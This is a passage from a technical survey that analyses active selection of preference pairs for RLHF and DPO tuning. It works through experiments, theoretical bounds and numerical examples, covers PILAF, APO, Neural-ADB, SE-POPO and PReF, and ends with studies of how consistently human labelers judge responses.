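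Geng and colleagues ran an experiment that defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. After they trained it to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After they used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. DPO had taught the model to change the number of headings in the preferred direction, and nothing in the data limited how far.

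The same approach worked on ordinary benchmarks. Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Melikidze and colleagues later used, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They tuned it to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and its average rose to 63.4. Tuning on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which has answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. The Qwen recipe needs no labeler because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better. GPT-4o's labels matched that assumption on 80.5% of pairs, and tuning on those labels instead gave 62.9. Where a recipe like this works, it is as much an alternative to random querying as to active querying.

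Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains rose with the average difference in quality until that difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. That threshold does not apply to the later experiment, where random pairs differed by 0.96 points and still produced far smaller gains than DRTS, perhaps because the two research groups used different judges and scoring methods.

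Two pairings made the model worse. In both, the preferred answer came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The probabilities of both answers fell during tuning. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the model's own, DPO can suppress good behavior. The same may have happened with the pairs from DTS and MaxMinLCB.

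Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for linear classifiers. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker one. Let α₀, α₁ and α₂ be the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. On average, an update moves the student toward the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one, and for a small step the student's cosine changes in proportion to

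(α₁ − α₂)(1 − α₀²) − (overlap between the student's errors and the teachers' errors).

Suppose the student's cosine is 0.9, which makes it about 86% accurate, and the teachers' cosines are 0.5 and 0.3, which make them 67% and 60% accurate. The first term is 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038. If the errors point in random directions, the overlap is typically about 0.5/√d, or 0.005 with 10,000 dimensions. The student therefore improves, even though both teachers are much less accurate. Training for too long undoes the benefit, because the student also learns the teachers' errors.

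### Information against the first training step

With noisy labels, the value a bandit theorem puts on a comparison conflicts with what DPO first learns from it. Let p be the probability that response y₁ beats y₂, and let u be the reward difference that the policy implies under DPO. Because DPO weights each update by the chance it gave the losing response of winning, a training step pushes u up in proportion to 1 − σ(u) if y₁ wins, and down in proportion to σ(u) if y₂ wins. The expected push is

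p(1 − σ(u)) − (1 − p)σ(u) = p − σ(u).

Before tuning, u is zero and σ(u) is ½, so the expected push is (2p − 1)/2. A single push is then either +½ or −½, and its variance is p(1 − p), the same factor that measures the statistical information in a label. The square of any single push is ¼, so

[(2p − 1)/2]² + p(1 − p) = ¼.

At the start of tuning, the more informative a comparison is, the less it moves the policy on average.

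| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Information per label, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Expected push per label, (2p − 1)/2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total push from 100 labels, with standard deviation | 0 ± 5 | 40 ± 3 |

A hundred labels on a pair of exactly tied responses move the policy only by chance, whereas if annotators prefer one response with probability 0.9, nearly all of the movement is in the right direction.

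Near-ties can still be worth querying. An untuned policy implies equal rewards for every pair, which is already correct for a tie, so the expected push should be zero. The push at p = 0.9 shrinks as the policy learns and disappears when u reaches 2.2. The theorems assume that the learner fits the labels exactly, which means training until the pushes balance, and the remaining error then depends on p(1 − p). Information therefore determines how accurate a complete fit will be, while the expected push determines how far a short tuning run will get. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, so they can reasonably query near-ties, but a developer who tunes with DPO for a few passes may do better with clear differences.

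### The same question with a deterministic judge

This derivation cannot by itself explain the ActiveUltraFeedback results. Melikidze and colleagues computed the judge's scores in advance, without random sampling, and the answer with the higher score won however small the margin. For any pair, p was therefore 0 or 1. The expected first push was as large for two answers scored 4.9 and 4.8 as for two scored 4.9 and 2.0, and p(1 − p) was zero for both pairs.

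The judge's labels could still act like noisy ones across prompts. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and when two answers are both strong, the judge's choice may depend on details that change from one prompt to the next. The pushes on those parameters would then partly cancel, as if p were close to ½, even though the judge would repeat each label exactly. The judge's mistakes would have the same effect. It agreed with UltraFeedback's existing labels on 76.7% of pairs, and its errors are probably most common when answers are close.

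Other explanations don't involve noise. Two strong answers may be so similar that learning to prefer one barely changes the parameters, or DPO may suppress a good answer because it was rejected. If the cause lies in DPO, a different tuning algorithm should give different results. Melikidze and colleagues tried identity preference optimization (IPO) and SimPO. IPO measures the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities relative to the starting model and moves it toward a fixed target. SimPO drops the starting model, compares average log-probabilities per token, and requires a margin between them. The table gives the average gain on all four benchmarks, with the average without AlpacaEval 2 in parentheses.

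| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 (0.036) | 0.123 (0.027) | 0.166 (0.057) |
| DTS | 0.023 (0.019) | 0.128 (0.012) | 0.103 (−0.041) |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 (0.013) | 0.007 (0.005) | 0.007 (0.003) |
| InfoMax | 0.016 (0.016) | −0.264 (−0.324) | 0.013 (0.005) |
| DRTS | 0.127 (0.083) | 0.158 (0.064) | 0.181 (0.070) |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 (0.067) | 0.126 (0.057) | 0.175 (0.064) |

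Random selection nearly catches up under IPO and SimPO. With SimPO, it trails DRTS by 0.015, which is no larger than the standard deviation between seeds. Its gain with SimPO is also higher than that of any rule with DPO, so a developer who uses DPO on random pairs could gain more by switching to SimPO than by changing how they choose pairs.

The choice of tuning algorithm explains only part of the bandit rules' poor results. DTS does as well as random selection under IPO, so its close pairs did contain something to learn. But all of its improvement from replacing DPO with IPO comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other benchmarks, DTS still trails random selection, and DRTS leads under all three algorithms. MaxMinLCB gained almost nothing with any algorithm, and InfoMax also failed with IPO, leaving the model unable to solve GSM8K problems.

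### Theorems about the tuned policy

If existing theorems bound the wrong quantity, one remedy is to prove theorems about the right one. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) start from the penalized objective, using the true reward instead of a learned one, and work out which pairs of responses to label.

Let Δ* be the true reward difference in a pair and Δ the difference the current policy implies. The steepest way to improve the objective corrects each pair in proportion to Δ* − Δ. DPO's expected push is σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ), which is about σ′(Δ) · (Δ* − Δ) when the two differences are close. DPO therefore gives too little weight to pairs with a large implied difference, by the factor σ′(Δ). A developer can correct this by drawing such pairs more often, in proportion to

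1/σ′(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ).

The three terms translate into a sampling method. For the constant, the method draws both responses from the current policy. For the two exponentials, it draws one response from a version of the policy that favors high implied rewards and the other from a version that favors low ones. Relative to near-ties, pairs with an implied reward difference of 4 then appear about 14 times as often as they would under the current policy alone. This exactly offsets the fact that each of their labels carries less information.

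Feng and colleagues prove that, with pairs drawn this way, a DPO step moves the policy in the direction that improves the true objective fastest, apart from a second-order error. They also show that after n labels the loss in the objective shrinks like d/n, where d is here the number of trainable parameters. This assumes BTL labels and a true reward that the network can represent exactly. Neither result rules out a better sampling method.

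Their general formula for the information in a label also covers rewards that are not linear in known features. It replaces the distance between feature vectors with the difference between the two responses' gradients, which measure how each response would change the model's parameters.

The practical version, PILAF, draws both responses from the current model half the time. Otherwise, it draws each response from a different mix of the current and starting models' next-token scores. With β at 0.1, one response uses 1.1 times the current model's scores minus 0.1 times the starting model's, and the other uses 0.9 times the current model's plus 0.1 times the starting model's. Generating pairs this way takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling but needs no extra labels.

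Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, using a reward model as the labeler. The table gives the final value of the objective, where higher is better. The reward model labeled a large batch of new responses in each round of the two-round runs, and new responses at every training step in the online runs.

| How the pairs were drawn | Two rounds | Online |
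|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Highest and lowest implied reward among eight | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the current policy, one from the starting model | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the two-round runs, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less labeling in the second round. It saves no labels in the first round, when the policy and the starting model are identical and PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling. If both rounds are the same size, PILAF saves about a fifth of all labels. Choosing the responses with the highest and lowest implied rewards out of eight also beat ordinary sampling, though by less than PILAF did. Large differences in implied reward can therefore help even when every response comes from a single model.

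Feng and colleagues treat sampling as a way to reach a fixed target with fewer labels. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show that it can also change the target. For IPO with unlimited labels, the best policy gives response i a probability proportional to

π₀(i) · e^(w_i/β),

where w_i is the average chance that i beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. A response's final probability therefore depends on which opponents it met.

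Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A beats both others. But if all three are equally common in the data, the average chance of winning, counting a response against itself as 50%, is 0.51 for A and 0.63 for B, so the tuned policy favors B. A has the highest average only if C makes up less than 2.5% of the sampled responses.

Under the BTL model this reversal cannot happen. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO ranks responses correctly under BTL whatever the sampling distribution, although sampling strong responses more often can make the policy concentrate on them more. For some tuning objectives, the best policy under BTL does not depend on the sampling distribution. The main question under BTL is therefore how quickly a selection rule reaches a good policy. If BTL fails, two developers with the same labelers and unlimited budgets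 can end up with different models because they chose different pairs, and a bound on the number of labels does not measure that difference.

The effect can build up when each tuned model supplies the next round's responses. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 80% probability, and β is 0.1. If every response in the data comes from the latest policy and the penalty always refers to the original model, the policy keeps cycling among the three. In this example, drawing half the responses from a fixed source stops the cycling. If preferences have a clear order and the latest policy also replaces the original model in the penalty, all the probability ends up on the best response.

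Chen and colleagues reproduced both patterns in simulations based on human ratings of sets of four responses, without tuning any language models. The circular preferences arose because the researchers compared different pairs on different qualities, such as helpfulness or correctness, so the simulations don't show how often real preferences are circular. Their analysis also assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution, which is not true of DRTS or PILAF.

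Chen and colleagues prove that for any set of preferences in which one response beats all the others, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank that response first. No single distribution works for every such set, so a developer has to learn something about the preferences before choosing one. They suggest using a dueling bandit for this, but leave the method to future work.

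## Whether the bounds say anything at the size of a language model

An upper bound on the suboptimality gap is useful only if it is smaller than the largest possible gap. Otherwise, theorists call it vacuous. For example, if no two responses to a prompt differ by more than 2 points of reward, a bound of 100 points holds for every policy, including an untuned one.

### The APO bound in numbers

Das and colleagues do not evaluate their bound numerically. The figures below are a separate calculation from their formula, with the constant C set to 1 and the logarithms dropped, which makes the bound look better than it is. Let θ* have length at most 1. The feature vectors also have length at most 1, so no reward difference exceeds 2, and κ is 2 + e² + e^(−2), or about 9.5. The bound is then

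gap ≤ d · √(9.5/T).

The table gives its value at 4,000 labels, the largest budget in the Gemma-2B experiment. The last layer produces vectors with 2,048 coordinates in Gemma-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Coordinates d | Bound on the gap at 4,000 labels | Labels needed for a bound of 1 | Lowest standard error at the worst pair, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 950 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 95,000 | 0.32 |
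| 2,048 | 100 | 40 million | 1.4 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 160 million | 2.0 |

With 2,048 coordinates, the guaranteed upper bound on the gap is 50 times the largest possible gap. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, which would have produced about 1.2 million comparisons at the maximum of 36 per prompt.

The appendix to the APO paper gives nearly all the constants and logarithms. Including them and setting δ to 0.05 raises the bound for 2,048 coordinates from 100 to about 6,000, and raises the number of labels required for ten coordinates from 950 to a few hundred million. Researchers rarely try to make the constants tight in proofs of this kind, so the formula is more useful for comparing values of d than for deciding how many labels to collect.

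The last column of the table separates slack in the proof from real difficulty. Each label carries at most 0.25 units of information, and T labels have to cover d directions. An unbiased estimate of the reward difference therefore has a standard error of at least about √(4d/T) on some pair, however the learner chooses its questions. With 2,048 coordinates and 4,000 labels, that is 1.4 on a scale where the largest difference is 2. If all 2,048 directions mattered equally and the learner knew nothing about θ* in advance, no algorithm could guarantee much accuracy with this many labels. The simplified APO bound is about 70 times larger than this minimum. A factor of 45 comes from controlling the error in every direction at once, and the rest comes from treating every label as if it were the least informative one.

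A vacuous bound is not evidence that APO works badly, and APO's reward model was more accurate than the random baseline's at these budgets. But the theorem can't explain that result, and a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy. The 1/√T rate has the same limitation, because it describes only how fast the bound falls. The actual gap may fall faster, or barely change while staying far below the bound.

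### The rare prompt, with numbers

Das and colleagues' case against random sampling does not depend on a large d, because their example of one odd prompt among N has only two dimensions. Two correct labels, one from each kind of prompt, are enough to recover θ* there. The labels pull the estimate with equal strength toward their feature differences, which are (1, 0) for a common prompt and (−1/2, √3/2) for the odd one. So the best-fitting vector of a given length points along the sum of these differences, (1/2, √3/2), which is the direction of θ*.

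However, the example's huge rewards make APO's own bound useless. With 10,000 prompts, random sampling loses 9.2 points at the odd prompt, and the simplified bound falls below that only after about 29 billion labels. A larger pool makes this worse, because κ is about (N − 1)².

The proof uses such rewards only for convenience, and the learner can still fail in a milder example. Let θ* have length 4, so that the better response's reward is 2 points higher at every prompt and the labeler picks it 88% of the time. A learner that has seen only common prompts will estimate the first coordinate to be near 2 and has no evidence about the second. If it then chooses the shortest vector that fits the data, as it would with a small penalty on length, its estimate is (2, 0). It picks the worse response at the odd prompt and loses 2 points.

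In this version κ is about 57, and the simplified APO bound is 120/√T regardless of the size of the pool. With a million prompts, the bound falls to 1 after about 14,500 labels, while 14,500 random draws have a 98.6% chance of missing the odd prompt. So the theorem can distinguish APO from random sampling when there are few features and moderate rewards, at least if C is 1. The average loss from random sampling is only 0.000002 here, so APO matters only to a developer who cares about the worst prompt. That developer could also find the odd prompt without adaptive querying, by grouping prompts by their features and labeling a few from each group.

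### When the worst prompt matters

If harms add up across users, the average loss is the right measure. A service that answers a million prompts a day receives a one-in-10,000 prompt about 100 times a day, and the average already counts failures on that prompt. The worst prompt matters more when a single failure is unacceptable, or when someone searches for failures. A person who wants instructions for making a poison can try different wordings until one works, then use it every time, however rare it was in the training pool.

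A guarantee on the average loss covers rare prompts only if the learner collects a very large number of labels. An average loss of ε allows a loss of 10,000ε on a prompt that makes up one in 10,000. To guarantee a loss below 1 on that prompt, the bound on the average must be below 0.0001. If the bound shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, reaching 0.0001 takes 100 million times as many labels as reaching 1. Labeling the rare prompt directly takes far fewer, provided the learner can find it.

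APO finds a dangerous request only if the request is in the pool and its features stand out. If a frozen language model represents the request much like an ordinary chemistry question, the request's uncertainty b falls as labels on chemistry questions accumulate, and APO's selection rule does not favor it. The reward scale is also a poor measure of harm, because under BTL a reward difference measures how consistently people choose one response over the other. If labelers reject a rude answer and a lethal one each 99% of the time in favor of a good answer, both get a reward 4.6 points below the good answer's, and the two failures count equally in the worst-prompt gap.

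### Features that the network learns

APO's features come from a frozen model, but developers usually train the whole reward network. If the true reward is not a linear function of the frozen features, no θ* fits it exactly, and more labels cannot remove the remaining error.

Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replace the linear reward with a neural network. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, works as follows in each round:

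1. Pick the prompt that has the most uncertain pair of responses, as APO does.
2. Take the response that the network currently scores highest.
3. Pair it with a response that has a high score, high uncertainty or both, using either an optimistic estimate or Thompson sampling.
4. Request a label and retrain the network on all the labels.

Neural-ADB measures uncertainty using the gradient of the network's output with respect to its p parameters, computed before training. In a very wide network, training hardly changes these gradients, so the network behaves like a linear model with p features. The analysis therefore still relies on fixed features, but with many more of them.

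The effective dimension is supposed to keep that number from mattering. In the notation used for APO, it is

d̃ = log det( I + V/(κλ) ) = Σ log( 1 + vᵢ/(κλ) ),

where V sums z zᵀ, suitably scaled, over all rounds and all pairs of responses, and vᵢ is its total in direction i. A direction in which responses hardly differ adds almost nothing. Suppose there are 2,048 directions, and vᵢ/(κλ) is 1,000 in ten of them and 0.001 in the rest. Then d̃ is about 71. If it were 1,000 in every direction, d̃ would be about 14,000.

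Verma and colleagues state that the gap at the worst prompt shrinks like √(d̃/T), which improves on APO and AE-Borda by a factor of √(d̃ log T). With a d̃ of 71 and 4,000 labels, √(d̃/T) is 0.13, which would be a useful guarantee. But the stated rate omits a factor of κ, compared with √κ in APO's bound, and a term that depends on the number of parameters.

That term is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which measures how much the queried pairs vary in the direction where they vary least. When the feature differences have p dimensions and length at most 1, this eigenvalue is at most 1/p, so the bound is at least κ√p times √(d̃/T). The bound also applies only once T exceeds about 8p² log(p/δ). The network in Verma and colleagues' experiments had 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, or 3,550 parameters, so the bound would apply only after more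 than a billion labels.

The proof also appears to contain an error. It needs a lower bound on the covariance of the queries to show that the labels cover every direction, but the stated condition gives only an upper bound. A learner that only asked about one direction would meet the condition and learn nothing about the others. APO's proof avoids this problem because APO always queries the most uncertain pair. Neural-ADB picks the prompt by uncertainty but then chooses responses partly for their high scores, so it cannot use the same argument.

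The experiments are more encouraging, although none involves a language model. Verma and colleagues drew random feature vectors with 20 coordinates, offered ten responses per prompt, and generated BTL labels from three non-linear reward functions (a square, a sine and a cosine). The optimistic version of Neural-ADB had a smaller average gap than random selection, APO and the other baselines on all three functions, and a smaller worst-prompt gap on the square and the sine but not the cosine. This shows that a neural reward model helps when the reward is far from linear. It is still unknown how small the effective dimension is for real responses, and measuring it would help explain APO's success on Gemma-2B more than the bound does.

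### Removing the exponential factor

A κ of 9.5 adds little to the data required, but κ grows quickly with the range of rewards. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the problem is worst when rewards add up over many steps. If each of 100 steps can contribute 0.1 points, two whole attempts can differ by 10 points, and κ is about 22,000. The paper proposes having people compare single actions, judged by how well things could go afterward, instead of whole attempts.

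*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* keeps comparisons of whole responses and changes the opponent. An error in the estimated reward equals the error in the estimated winning probability divided by the slope of the logistic function, and that slope is tiny when one response is much better than the other. SE-POPO, the paper's algorithm, therefore works in stages, each with a fixed opponent policy:

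1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and request a label.
2. Update the policy, with a bonus for reward functions under which it would beat the opponent more often.
3. At the end of the stage, make the resulting policy the new opponent.

While the opponent is weak, each stage can produce a policy that beats it by a constant amount of reward. About R stages are therefore enough to produce a good opponent, where R is the largest reward difference. When a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1 point, it falls short of the best response's reward by at most 20R times the gap between their probabilities of beating that opponent, with no exponential factor.

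For an average loss of ε, the number of labels is of order

d · R⁷ · log|𝓡| / ε²,

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. This settles an open question in theory, because earlier work had suggested that exponential growth might be unavoidable. But the seventh power is expensive. R⁷ is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21, where the labeler would make about one mistake in a billion. Against a bound that contains e^(2R), the crossover is near 7, or one mistake in a thousand. For the example with 2,048 coordinates and an R of 2, with log|𝓡| about equal to d, the formula gives about 540 million labels, compared with 40 million for APO. It also limits only the average loss over prompts, so it permits a policy that fails on the rare one. And it assumes that the winning probability is linear in known features of the pair, which is not generally true when the reward is linear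 and labels follow BTL, although the paper extends the result to other classes of functions.

The measured gains are small. Llama-3-8B models tuned for three rounds with SE-POPO, XPO (another exploration method) and iterative DPO, using a reward model as the labeler, had final win rates of 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4% on held-out prompts. A separate test with iterative DPO compared two choices of opponent. After three rounds, the tuned model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time if both responses in each training pair came from the latest policy, and 89.4% if one of them always came from the starting model. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is far from exponential.

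### Where the dimension really is small

The number of coordinates can be small if most of the reward model already exists. In Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, a user's reward is a weighted sum of base rewards that everyone shares:

r_user(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y).

One base reward may favor formal responses and another short ones. A network learns the base rewards φ from earlier users, and a new user's answers are used only to fit the J weights. In tests with 40 answers per user, going beyond about six base rewards helped little. The theorems assume known features and a linear reward, and this design satisfies both assumptions if the new user's taste is a mixture of the base rewards already learned.

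The method, called PReF, draws a prompt at random and looks for the pair of responses with the largest b, computed with the same matrix H that APO uses. It finds the direction in which the weights are most uncertain and steers the language model to write one response that scores high in that direction and one that scores low, so it need not search a stored list.

With six weights and the same simplifications as before, the APO formula gives a bound of 4.8 after 15 answers, the budget PReF aims for, and a bound of 1 after about 340. The guarantee is therefore still uninformative at that budget, although the number of answers needed to reach a bound of 1 is about 23 times the budget, compared with 10,000 times for Gemma-2B. Shenfeld and colleagues use a cruder confidence set, whose radius grows like d·e^d. They note that the radius doesn't affect which pair PReF selects, and they expect a better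 analysis to tighten it.

They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF fitted each volunteer's weights to their first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer came from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and the other was a version of that answer adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices, presumably because some people gained much more than others.

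This is good evidence that 15 answers can give a system useful information about a person. It is weaker evidence for active querying, because no volunteers answered randomly chosen questions. The comparison with random questions comes from a separate test in which language models supplied the labels. In that test, PReF needed 15 answers to reach the accuracy that random questions reached with more than 40. It would also have been useful to show volunteers a response adapted to someone else's weights, since people may prefer a rewritten response even when it isn't adapted to them.

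The main evidence that six dimensions are enough also comes from simulated users. In one dataset, language models played 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, so the preferences were low-dimensional by design. The other dataset began with PRISM, but few of its users had judged the same responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues added synthetic judgments until every prompt had 50. Collecting that many from real people would be a large annotation project, which the count of 15 answers per new user doesn't include. Users can also describe their taste in words. On PRISM, responses guided by a short instruction from the participant won 61.9% of comparisons against the unadapted model, while PReF won 76.7% with five answers and 80.2% with ten. A language model again judged the comparisons.

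With so few answers, information about other users can matter as much as the choice of questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) argue that a single best estimate of each user's weights is unreliable. PRISM users had only 5.7 conversations on average, about one for each weight that PReF would fit. Their method, VRF, represents a user as a probability distribution that narrows as answers arrive, and derives the weights by comparing that distribution with patterns learned from the whole population. It also makes less confident predictions when the base rewards give conflicting results for a pair. An average difference of 2 points normally implies an 88% chance that the user prefers the higher-scoring response, but if the base rewards' differences have a variance of 4 around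 that average, VRF lowers the chance to 78%. Lee and colleagues report higher accuracy than PReF on three benchmarks, both for users seen in training and for new ones. VRF does not choose its questions, so this gain comes entirely from better use of the answers.

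## Whether people answer as the theorems assume

Most of the theorems are about fitting one reward to labels from everybody. They treat each label as an independent toss of a biased coin, whose bias is the logistic function σ of the reward difference. This assumes that labelers share one reward, that their errors are independent, that only the reward difference affects how often they err, and that their behavior doesn't change as the work goes on. PReF and VRF don't make the first assumption, because they fit a separate reward for each user.

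### One reward for everyone

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labelers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as divergent if labelers preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divergent, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between labelers, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

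These rates alone do not rule out a shared reward. If every pair had a reward difference of 2, BTL labelers would each pick the better response 88% of the time, and four of them would be unanimous on only 60% of pairs. The reasons for the disagreements are harder to reconcile with one reward. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted them by the cause of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, and the table leaves out disputes about refusals.

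| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |

Most of these causes are differences in taste. The sorting is uncertain, because a plausible reason for a disagreement is easy to find afterward, and the researchers who sorted the same examples agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). But on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some labelers significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, which carelessness and near-ties don't easily explain.

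Pooling such labels can produce a reward that misrepresents the group. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer response A with a reward difference of 2, and 40% prefer B with a difference of 4. The average reward is 0.4 higher for B, but A wins 53.6% of comparisons. As labels accumulate, a BTL model fitted to the pooled data therefore converges to a reward that is 0.14 higher for A.

Reward models trained on real data also obscure disagreement among labelers. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict the majority's scores. It predicted an average difference of 1.57 points between the two responses when labelers agreed, and 1.34 when some significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

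Active querying makes this problem worse, because a divided group looks like a near-tie. In the example with A and B, a learner needs about 800 labels before the estimated difference is two standard errors from zero. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, which queries pairs whose order is still uncertain, would keep querying this pair to collect them. The labels would show which response wins more votes, but not that there are two groups with strong and opposite preferences.

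### Errors that repeat

When one person supplies many labels, that person's tastes affect all of them. If the errors in n labels have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single label. With a correlation of only 0.05, 100 labels are worth about 17 independent ones, and no number of labels is worth more than 20 independent ones.

A confidence interval that assumes independence would be about 2.4 times too narrow for those 100 labels. This matters more for active learning than for random sampling, because an active learner uses the width of its intervals to choose questions. It will stop asking about a topic too early. Dividing each topic's questions among many labelers reduces the correlation.

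Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give evidence that some errors are biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, they measured how much each person's ratings differed between similar prompts. The less consistent half of people gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Comparisons may also be less sensitive than ratings to how people use a scale.

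Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which people favored assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. If all labelers share this error, BTL may fit their answers perfectly and every theorem may hold, but the learned reward will include a reward for sounding confident.

High agreement between groups can't rule out such a bias, because the groups can share it. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports that random halves of the human labels gave almost the same aggregate preferences, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. Averages over many people can therefore be very stable even when individuals disagree.

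### The same question on another day

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their own choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal memories and the other without. The answers came from GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-Opus-5. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

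| First judgment | Same side after three days |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

This is weaker evidence against BTL than it looks. If a labeler prefers one response with probability p, two independent answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, or a reward difference of about 1.4. So a labeler with a stable reward and BTL noise would be just as inconsistent. The test also counted a change to "about the same" as a mismatch. With so few comparisons, the difference between slight and strong preferences is about 1.4 standard errors.

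To separate random error from differences in taste and from change over time, a study would need to show the same pairs again to the same person on the same day, to the same person later, and to other people. If labelers share a fixed reward and make independent errors, all three agreement rates should be equal.

Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme cases in PRISM. In one, the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, and the same person rated this identical exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This case comes from 44 identical exchanges that they chose because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such changes are. Among all 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated, 20% had ratings at least 15 points apart. By contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's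 judgments were highly stable when they saw the same two responses again after a long delay and in reverse order. They were judging how similar the responses were, which may be easier than deciding which is better.

Few studies have measured fatigue in preference labeling. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three labeling formats, with five people using each. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour with a plain choice between two responses, by 0.06 with a five-point scale, and by 0.03 with the paper's proposed format. The groups are too small to rank the formats reliably. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied a sentiment-labeling project with three people. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, where agreement was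 falling most steeply. The longer runs could mean that people were labeling without paying much attention.

Fatigue does more harm when the learner controls the order of questions. A random order spreads answers from tired labelers evenly over easy and hard pairs. An active learner that settles the easy pairs first leaves the hard ones for later, when labelers may be least careful. But Kaufmann and colleagues note that labelers may become more accurate as they get used to a task. In that case, the learner bases its first choices on the least reliable labels.

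### What happens near a tie

The value that the theorems place on near-ties depends on how people behave when two responses are almost equally good. In general, the information in one label about the reward difference Δ is

(dp/dΔ)² / ( p(1 − p) ),

where p is the probability of choosing the first response. Under BTL, dp/dΔ equals p(1 − p), so the formula reduces to p(1 − p).

Suppose people choose at random when the difference Δ is below 1 and follow BTL otherwise. Below that threshold, p is ½ for every Δ, so dp/dΔ is zero and the label carries no information about which response is better.

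| Reward difference | Information under BTL | Information with coin flips below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The best pair to query is now one just above the threshold. Many coin flips on one pair would still reveal that the difference is small, but never which response has the higher reward. Das and colleagues sorted dialogue pairs by reward difference, and 43% of the pairs differed by at most 1 point. On that pool, this kind of labeler would flip a coin for 43% of the pairs queried by a random baseline and for all the pairs queried by a rule that chose only near-ties.

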